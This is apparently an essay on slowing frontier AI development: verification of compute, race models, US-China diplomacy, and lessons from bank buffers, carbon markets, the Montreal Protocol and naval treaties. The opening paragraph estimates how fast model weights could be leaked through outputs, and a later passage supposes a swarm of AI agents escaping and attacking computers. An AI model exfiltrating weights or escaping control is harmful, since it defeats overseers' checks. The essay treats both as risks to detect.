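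Suppose the permitted computation gives each token that was actually sent a probability of 0.99. Each token can then carry about 0.0145 bits of unexplained information (−log₂ 0.99, similar to the calculation for perplexity), and a million tokens can carry about 1.8 kilobytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, so sending it out this way would take about 550 trillion tokens. A much smaller leak, such as the result of one experiment, could still be useful to someone.

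This approach is still at the research stage. The working paper version of the system overview calls its design a first, high-level one that critics should attack on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. A registry of new chips could therefore come much sooner than a reliable check on how a rival uses them.

Even a working system would produce false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, but that a cheater would have little to fear if it could dismiss every anomaly as a fault. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would eventually establish whether an anomaly was a fault or cheating. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could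 help the two governments discuss an alarm, but it would not give either the right to inspect the other's computers.

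## What competition does to a slowdown

A company might refuse to slow down even if it could prove that it had, because a rival could use the time to overtake it. Whether a slowdown lasts depends mostly on what each company expects its rivals to do and on how far ahead the leader is.

### Two companies, four outcomes

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is. In Carlsmith's example, a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it alone rushes to superintelligence, a 60% chance if its rival gets there first, and a 10% chance if neither rushes.

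The same figures can be applied to two companies, A and B. Suppose each values extinction at 0 and a surviving world at 100 if it leads, 40 if its rival leads and 70 if they share influence. If both rush, each has an even chance of leading. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| A rushes | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If B slows, A does better by slowing too (63 against 50). If B rushes, A does better by rushing (33 against 16). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides slowing and both sides rushing are stable outcomes, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should slow only if it thinks B is at least 57% likely to do the same. Outside checks can raise that estimate. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will cheat can make that assumption come true.

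Small changes in belief bring the prisoner's dilemma back. If each company put the risk from its own rush at 30% instead of 50%, rushing alone would be worth 70, more than the 63 from slowing together. Rushing alone is worth more whenever that estimate is below 37%. The dilemma also returns if the risk from rushing is still 50% but a joint slowdown reduces it only to 30%, because slowing together would then be worth 49, slightly less than rushing alone. Carlsmith adds that someone who does not believe in the risk at all will rush regardless and would not want an agreement.

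### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known formal model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e ("enmity") measures how much it minds losing.

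Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way would earn it almost s − Δ, while letting the leader win earns it (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gives up the race as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that much:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

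With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. The leader chooses complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

The paper also concluded that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later corrected this. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, the model gives an average chance of disaster of about 70% if nobody knows any capability, 87% if each team knows only its own, and 80% if everything is public. AI companies already know roughly how good their own models are, so in this example publishing that information would make the race somewhat safer.

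### Small cuts and full stops

In both models, teams choose once. Under a real agreement, companies would choose again every month and could respond to cheating, which helps small slowdowns more than large ones.

Suppose two companies agree to cut their speed by the same fraction, and one that cheats can run at full speed for three months before its rival finds out. The cheater gains three months' progress on a rival that has stopped, but only 0.6 months on a rival running at 80% speed. In the table, each month of lead is worth 8 units, and cheating ends the agreement and its safety benefit. The benefit figures are invented, and they rise more slowly as the cut gets deeper.

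| Matched cut in speed | Safety benefit to each company | Lead gained by cheating | Value of that lead | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0.6 months | 4.8 | No |
| 50% | 18 | 1.5 months | 12 | No |
| 100% | 20 | 3 months | 24 | Yes |

If cheating took six months to discover, only the 20% cut would survive. Companies could start with a cut that small and deepen it as inspections improved. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests that companies could tighten risk limits step by step, each responding to the others, once they trust the same assessors. It considers this very fragile because one defector could set everyone racing again.

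Even a small matched cut fails in some circumstances. If being two weeks ahead were enough to win everything, a company would gain almost as much by cheating on a 20% cut as by cheating on a full stop. An agreement can also break down when a decisive breakthrough is close. A company that needed only two more months of full-speed work could finish before anyone discovered it was cheating, so the threat of retaliation would do little to deter it. And if making AI safe takes many extra years, a 20% cut provides almost no safety benefit, so companies would lose little safety by cheating.

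### How long a lead lasts

A leader can also slow down without any agreement, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Suppose it is nine months ahead and drops to half speed while the follower continues at full speed. The leader makes half a month's progress each month and the follower makes a whole one, so the gap closes by half a month every month and the follower catches up after 18 months. In general:

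months until the follower catches up = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

If a developer with a nine-month lead slows to half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after 18 months. The leader makes nine months' progress in that time, so slowing down has gained nine months. If the leader had stopped completely, the rival would have caught up after nine months, and the gain would also have been nine months. Against a rival at full speed, a leader can gain no more time than its lead, however much it slows down.

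If the follower also slows because it has less to copy, the answer changes. In the table, the lead is still nine months and the leader still moves at half speed.

| Follower's speed | Months until it catches up | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 9 months |
| 80% | 30 | 15 months |
| 60% | 90 | 45 months |
| 50% | never | no limit |

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. If the lead is six months, taking a year to close it means China would advance at half its current speed. If American companies slowed to half speed instead, and China's copying slowed in proportion, China would advance at 75% of its current speed. It would catch up after two years, and the United States would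 have gained 12 months, the same as from a halt.

This may be slightly optimistic, because the follower can keep copying what the leader has already done and may not slow down until it has nearly caught up. But the size of the lead roughly matches government tests that put Chinese models six to eight months behind. On these figures, American companies could together gain between half a year and a year without China's cooperation, which is at best the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. Amodei accepts this constraint, and Berkowitz quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

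One American company acting alone has much less room to slow down, because its closest rivals are usually only a few months behind. A company two months ahead that drops to half speed loses its lead in four months. It could keep going at half speed and fall behind, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It could still publish safety research, but the companies that stayed in would pose the same danger as before.

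A lead also depends on security. The AI Futures Project points out that China could steal a model soon after an American company trained it, so racing ahead might produce no lead. A company that slowed down while it improved its security could end up with a larger lead once models became very dangerous. The United States could also speed up again if China came close, although the time it had already gained would help little if nobody had used it.

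### Ways a graded limit fails

A company can break a limit secretly or abandon it openly. Open withdrawal is a particular danger between countries, because a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promises. Carlsmith suggests that countries might have to deter it by threatening cyberattacks or even military strikes on data centres, but admits that such threats increase the risk of war.

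Companies can also comply with a limit while shifting their effort to whatever it doesn't cover. A cap on training runs doesn't restrict experiments, and a perplexity ceiling encourages them to use more reinforcement learning. The largest gap in international limits is research on algorithms, which doesn't need a conspicuous building. Carlsmith thinks a committed government could restrict this research at home fairly well. But being sure that nobody anywhere was doing it would take a frightening amount of surveillance.

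Announcing a limit in advance gives companies a reason to rush. Suppose a law will halve their speed in a year, and they respond by working 20% faster until then. They enter the slowdown with an extra 2.4 months of progress, which cancels the first 4.8 months of its effect. They may also take more risks in that year. Short notice reduces the problem but leaves less time to train auditors.

Newcomers and developers outside the agreement will eventually catch up, even with far less hardware. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute of a leader that had stopped would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on algorithms, or faster if AI did the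 research. Open-weight developers make this worse, because once they publish a dangerous model, nobody else has to repeat the work. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but probably not for decades.

Finally, each side can interpret the rules in its own favour. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did something like this with an agreement between President Trump and President Xi in November. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke only of "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A cap on "capabilities research" would be at least as open to dispute, and every doubtful interpretation would make the other side more suspicious.

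### What companies did after September 2026

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all endorsed pacing by the end of the day Amodei published his essay, but far fewer changed what their companies did.

| Company | Position on pacing | Main steps since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Admitted evaluators; delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; 14-day wait before using new models in research |
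| OpenAI | Endorsed it | Began narrower pilots with evaluators; postponed its stock market listing |
| Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | Google signed the White House Accord |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote "Dario is right" | Signed the Accord |
| Meta | Chief scientist signed the employees' letter | Signed the Accord |
| Nvidia | Opposed it | Signed the Accord |

Only Anthropic's delay and waiting period directly limit the speed of development, and Lifland estimates that they would postpone AI milestones by days or weeks. Anthropic has also not always welcomed outside scrutiny. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* notes that the company decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

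Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to go public in 2026. But on 29 September OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company can endorse a slower industry and keep racing until the others slow down, which is the sensible choice in the payoff table if it doubts that they will.

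### Why companies cannot simply agree

The companies could sign an agreement to slow down together, but that could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering whether it had benefits. A joint promise to hold back research or space out releases could closely resemble such an agreement. Good motives are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

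Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Pachocki's common limits on perplexity and a shared minimum interval between releases would both raise this problem. Companies take less legal risk if they exchange methods for safety testing or jointly ask the government for a rule. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would remove most of the legal risk, and Congress could also exempt a narrowly defined safety agreement.

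Pacing therefore depends on the government because of the antitrust obstacle. In *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, Hsiao (2026) described lawmakers as facing AI companies that wanted a coordinated slowdown but said they could not arrange it alone, and a chip supplier that disputed the need for one.

### The White House Accord

President Trump opposed new restrictions from the start. Two days after Amodei's essay, he and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed in a public phone call that they opposed regulating AI, as 정 (2026) reported in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*.

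On 29 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary.

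None of the reported terms limits the speed of development. Basu summed them up as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The signatories and the White House already interpret the Accord differently. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called it only "a start". It also mentions future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The Accord could still help pace development, because a later speed limit would need the same auditors.

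### Washington and Beijing

China's first response was hostile. White reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused American organisations of "fearmongering", and that China had no plans to slow down. But at about the same time, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information. The government's worry about losing control of the country gives it some reason to want limits on AI, though perhaps not the ones American companies want.

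Xi visited the White House later in September. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

The channel resembles a nuclear hotline. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident. The channel makes a dangerous misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. It might help a later agreement by giving officials practice in sharing bad news.

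Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. He said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for cooperation. But on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

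Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest reported result was an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions, including on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The restrictions may lengthen that lead and so give American companies more room to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown is not a trick to keep it behind.

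### Who gains and who decides

Sacks suspects that pacing is a bid for regulatory capture, and his suspicion deserves a serious answer because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. If every company runs at half speed, followers take twice as long to reach the leader's current position. Anthropic was probably the leader in September and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It has since accepted a delay that applies to no one else, which is some evidence of sincerity, but it would lose much less from a short delay than it would gain from a permanent advantage. Whether pacing amounts to capture depends largely on the rule, since a cap on the share of compute protects the leader more than a cap on the total amount does.

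Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the rules. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf also expects independent evaluators to be captured if they lack the government powers that back bank supervisors. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's investors matched that salary, the evaluators would not be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

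Anthropic dropped its conditional promise to pause when competition grew, which supports Karpf's point about revision. The evidence on evaluators is more mixed so far. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and has publicly contradicted it. Amodei also asked from the beginning for governments to require embedded evaluators, and in November he called for a law that would let the government block training. Those proposals address part of Karpf's objection, but only if legislators, not the companies, decide what the law requires.

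Nvidia questioned whether a slowdown was needed at all. In August, its CEO, Jensen Huang, had said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). In September he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, and CBS News quoted him as wanting to go "as fast as we can" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He also suggested that warnings about AI hacking served as a sales pitch, though Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest of its own because it sells the chips.

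According to 정, Huang argued that safety is an engineering problem and need not slow development. In his view, companies can build good test environments and refuse to release anything they have not shown to be safe. This is reasonable for most products, and better testing would help under any policy. But refusing to release an unsafe model does not prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

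Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, supports the ability to slow down and worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator poses less of this risk because it can approve AI systems without owning any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Rivals such as the United States and China have no neutral body to do that job. An international agency would have to examine each side's most valuable secrets before approving a new model, and each side would expect the other to steal them. Governments might then merge their projects into one, or let the strongest country enforce the rules on everyone else. Either could leave a few people in control of the most powerful technology.

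Carlsmith acknowledges that racing could have the same result if one company or government got far enough ahead. A slowdown would give legislatures and courts more time to prepare, and several independent bodies with powers that expire would be harder to abuse than a single permanent one. A modest limit that each country enforces on its own companies avoids most of the danger, because nobody has to share secrets or hand power to an international agency, but it gives each country less assurance that the other has slowed down.

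## What adjustable limits have achieved in other fields

Governments have imposed adjustable limits on banks, polluters, chemical companies and navies, all of which had rivals and reasons to resist. Four of these limits have records long enough to show when such schemes work and how people get around them.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

A bank's capital is the funding it gets from shareholders, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, designed an extra capital requirement that rises during lending booms and falls when conditions worsen. It is mainly meant to keep banks strong enough to continue lending in a crisis. A higher requirement also makes loans slightly more expensive, which may restrain the boom.

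The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) ties the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap. This is private debt as a percentage of national income, minus its long-term trend:

- gap below 2 points: buffer = 0
- gap between 2 and 10 points: buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2)
- gap above 10 points: buffer = 2.5%

The buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. If the gap is 6 points, the buffer is 1.25%, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another €1.25 billion of capital.

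Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in required capital, but a cut takes effect immediately. A rule for AI would probably need the opposite pattern. Banks can use the extra capital in a crisis only if regulators release it then, whereas a limit on AI development has to be tightest during a crisis.

Regulators have mostly ignored the formula. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) found that the credit gap explained only about 5% of the variation in buffers across 29 European countries between 2015 and 2023. *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?* (Herz and Keller, 2023) also found that the gap was not crucial to regulators' decisions. The ECB (2019), the euro area's central bank, described a round of buffer increases made while the gap was below its trigger in all but two countries.

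The regulators had good reasons not to follow the formula strictly. Debt had fallen well below its trend after the crisis, and the median gap in Döme and Sigmund's data was about −17 points. A country that followed the formula strictly would usually have had no buffer to release when the pandemic struck. The Basel Committee never wanted regulators to follow it mechanically, and its current guideline, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), still warns that the gap does not work well as a gauge everywhere or all the time.

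The formula does better in hindsight. Döme and Sigmund calculate that it would have made EU banks build up almost €290 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006, more than the roughly €240 billion governments later spent supporting them. But the committee chose the thresholds by looking at past crises, so this is not an independent test. The €290 billion figure is also an upper bound, because it assumes that banks would not have counted capital they already held toward the requirement.

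According to the Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022), eight of the committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a buffer or had announced one by early 2020, and seven of them cut it when the pandemic began. Researchers disagree about how much this helped. *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply* (Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig, 2023) found that the release raised the average European bank's lending by about 5.6 percentage points of its total assets, mostly in mortgages. *Doubling Down* (Jude and Levieuge, 2024) found that for each percentage point released, interest rates on company loans fell by about 0.11 percentage points more than in countries without a release. The Basel Committee considered the evidence weaker for these releases than for other cuts in capital requirements, perhaps because so few countries had a buffer to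 release. The effect is also hard to isolate because governments were supporting their economies in many other ways.

Switzerland provides better evidence about whether tightening a limit slows anything. In February 2013 it announced a buffer that applied only to home mortgages. *Effects of Macroprudential Policies on Bank Lending and Credit Risks* explains that the authorities kept their deliberations confidential, so banks could not anticipate the decision and rush to lend beforehand. Banks constrained by the buffer then expanded their mortgage lending more slowly and lent a smaller share of each home's value.

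Many banks estimate the risks of their own loans, so they may be able to evade the buffer by reporting that the loans are safer than they are. *Do capital requirements really reduce the riskiness of banks (2023)* points out that a higher requirement gives banks more reason to do this because it reduces their profits. An AI company could evade a limit in a similar way by labeling capabilities research as safety work.

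Regulators may also be more lenient with those who pay them. Döme and Sigmund found that buffers were about 0.4 percentage points higher in countries where banks did not help fund their own supervision. The result is only weakly significant and rests on a few countries, but it is a reason for caution about funding AI evaluators through a levy on developers. The levy would at least need to be one that developers could not reduce or withhold.

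Many countries no longer wait for a credit gauge to show risk before requiring banks to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had adopted, or were adopting, a buffer of 0.5% to 2% for normal times. Regulators can release it after a shock that no credit gauge would have predicted. The equivalent for AI would be a moderate limit that applies before any test shows danger.

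### The EU carbon market's stability reserve

The EU's emissions trading system requires power stations, factories and airlines to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU issues fewer allowances each year, and companies can save or sell any they do not need. After the recession of 2008–09, companies held so many surplus allowances that the price was low and they had little reason to cut emissions.

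Since 2019, a market stability reserve has adjusted the supply of allowances using a formula based on the number in circulation, which the European Commission publishes every year.

| Allowances in circulation | Change in auctions over the following 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Cut by 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Cut by the excess over 833 million |
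| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Increased by 100 million |

Semenova (2026) reported in *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* that 1,023,494,202 EU carbon allowances were in circulation in 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026), 190,494,202 allowances will go into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027. That is exactly the number in circulation minus 833 million, and nobody had to negotiate it.

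The EU added the second band in 2023 to remove a sudden jump in the number of allowances withheld. Under the earlier rule, the Commission would have withheld about 200 million allowances if 834 million were in circulation, but none if 832 million were. With 834 million in circulation, it would now withhold one million. A threshold rule for AI research would have the same flaw as the EU's earlier rule.

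Prices responded before the reserve opened. An allowance cost less than €10 for most of the period from 2012 to 2017. In 2018 legislators agreed to double the reserve's intake and cancel some of the allowances it held, and the price passed €20 that year. It briefly passed €100 in February 2023. By 2024, power stations and factories in the system were emitting about half as much as in 2005.

The reserve was only one cause of this, because the EU was also tightening the overall cap and subsidising renewable energy, and gas prices changed dramatically. The cancellations are easier to measure. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reported that the EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances since 2023. That is roughly three years of emissions at the current rate. Companies had little immediate use for many of these allowances,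 so the cancellations mainly prevent emissions in later years.

The formula can also cause a policy meant to cut emissions to increase them, as the economists Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed. Suppose a government announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years. Companies expect to need fewer allowances by then, so the price falls today, and they emit more and save fewer allowances. With fewer allowances in circulation, the reserve takes in fewer and the EU cancels fewer. Total emissions can therefore rise. A formula for AI could go wrong similarly if companies changed their behaviour in anticipation of its next result.

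How much the reserve takes in also depends on how the number of allowances in circulation is defined. In July 2026 the Commission proposed counting airlines' past use of allowances, which would reduce that number by about 173 million, according to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) from ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets. If that correction had applied to the 2025 figure, the reserve would have taken in about 17 million allowances instead of 190 million. The climate think tank Sandbag objects in its brief *EU ETS review* (2026) that the new definition in effect raises the reserve's thresholds.

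Politicians have kept the formula but repeatedly changed its settings. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2023/852* (2023) kept the intake rate at 24% until 2030 because 12% would not prevent the surplus from growing. In 2026, the Commission proposed returning to 12% from 2028, arguing that a slower intake would suit a market with fewer allowances. The European Commission's *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026) had already proposed stopping the cancellations. Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* reported that some politicians wanted to weaken the whole system much further or suspend it. In October, negotiators provisionally agreed to keep the cancellations but raise their threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances.

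The limit therefore stayed political under an automatic rule. But the EU no longer had to fight over the supply every year, and anyone who wanted a looser rule had to persuade the legislature to change it publicly.

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals drift up and destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the layer over Antarctica every spring, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs.

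The protocol limits each country's production and its consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each chemical by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys, much as an auditor might convert different chips into H100 equivalents.

The first schedule was far too weak. It required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by mid-1998, and at that rate chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere. But the treaty required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years, and it let members speed up the schedule for any chemical already on the list without a new round of ratification. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, and the change binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 the members decided to end developed countries'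 use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls through adjustable limits. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

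Chemistry and economics made CFCs much easier to phase out. Customers wanted cold food and soft foam, and did not care which chemicals were used to produce them. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Countries outside the protocol also had reasons to join. The protocol forbids members to trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and it required them to ban imports of non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could not profit by supplying members, and it risked losing its own supply. From 1990, a fund paid for developing countries to switch to alternatives. Every country eventually joined.

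Some producers cheated anyway. Smugglers sold CFCs in the United States in the 1990s, when legal supplies were running out. A more serious breach emerged in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, which is used to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries had been reporting almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, where environmental investigators had already found foam factories using the chemical. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

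The scientists detected this without inspecting any factories, because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and a few stations can measure it. They still needed about six years from the start of the increase to publish the finding. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, which changes over decades, but detecting a secret AI project after six years would be much too late.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

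In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning enormous new battleships that they could hardly afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, built or planned, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 was close to his plan.

It set a ceiling on each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, with a lower ceiling for aircraft carriers.

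| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and its signatories agreed to start almost none for ten years. Tonnage meant a ship's displacement, or weight, in a standard condition without fuel. The treaty did not provide for inspections, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch.

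The treaty stopped the battleship race for nearly fifteen years. The United States abandoned a class of six battleships it had already begun, and Japan gave up a building programme that had helped push its naval spending to almost a third of the national budget. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific.

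Competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. The navies soon began building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a total, and in 1929 the US Congress authorised 15 more. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits for the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets. It allowed fewer ships with 8-inch guns, so designers produced large cruisers with many 6-inch guns instead.

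The United States and Japan also each converted two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into large aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers soon became more important than battleships.

Some governments cheated on weight. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Japan understated the size of its Mogami class and later replaced the ships' 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones.

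Japan eventually left the treaty because of the ratio, which many of its officers regarded as a humiliation. Those officers gained influence in the 1930s, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. The limits expired at the end of 1936. The following year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States had signed a replacement treaty with an escalator clause, which let them build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did. They used it in 1938 to raise their limit to 45,000 tons.

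The long halt did not leave a large overhang. Shipyards and armour works had closed or shrunk for lack of orders, and Britain had to buy armour plate from Czechoslovakia when it rearmed. This fits Calero's point that several years of restriction would also slow the growth of the chip supply. That point would not apply to a limit on research that let companies keep buying chips to serve customers.

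### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The Montreal Protocol had four advantages: people could count the chemicals, users had substitutes, few companies made them, and countries outside the treaty faced a penalty. The other limits had only some of these advantages.

| Condition | Bank buffer | Carbon market | Montreal Protocol | Naval treaty | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable quantity | Partly: banks estimate their own risks | Yes: tonnes | Yes: tonnes | Yes: tons of warship | Chips yes, capability no |
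| Acceptable substitutes | Banks can raise more capital | Cleaner energy, at a cost | Yes | Cruisers and carriers, which kept the race going | Existing models, for customers only |
| Few producers | No | No: thousands of sites | Yes | Yes: five navies | Yes, for now |
| Measures against outsiders | Foreign banks face the same buffer on local loans | A carbon charge on some imports | Trade ban | None until 1936 | Chip controls, which joining would not lift |

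Frontier AI clearly meets the condition of having few producers. A handful of companies train the leading models, and most of them depend on the same few chip suppliers. That advantage will shrink as training a model of a given capability becomes cheaper. The carbon market shows that a limit can work with thousands of participants, but that market relies on courts and a single legislature, which the United States and China don't share.

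Computing power is about as easy to count as warships were, though chips are easier to hide than battleships. A tonne of CFC-11 destroys the same amount of ozone every year, but a given amount of computing power can do more as algorithms improve, so a limit on chips would have to keep tightening just to hold capability steady. Air monitoring stations also can't detect a forbidden experiment.

A company under a cap on research can keep selling its existing models, much as DuPont could sell other coolants. But a government that wants the most powerful AI for its armed forces has no harmless alternative. In this respect, limits on AI are more like limits on battleships than limits on coolants, and the naval treaty suggests that a rival would accept a smaller share for some years but not indefinitely.

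The United States can already put strong pressure on outsiders by denying them advanced chips, but its controls on China include no terms that China could meet to have them lifted. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could end the trade ban against it by joining, and poor countries also got money to help them comply. An equivalent for AI would let a country buy chips once it accepted the limit and the inspections. A smaller version, based on the foreign banks' buffer, would require any company selling AI in a country to follow that country's limit wherever it did its research. Either offer would be worth less to China as its own chipmakers improved.
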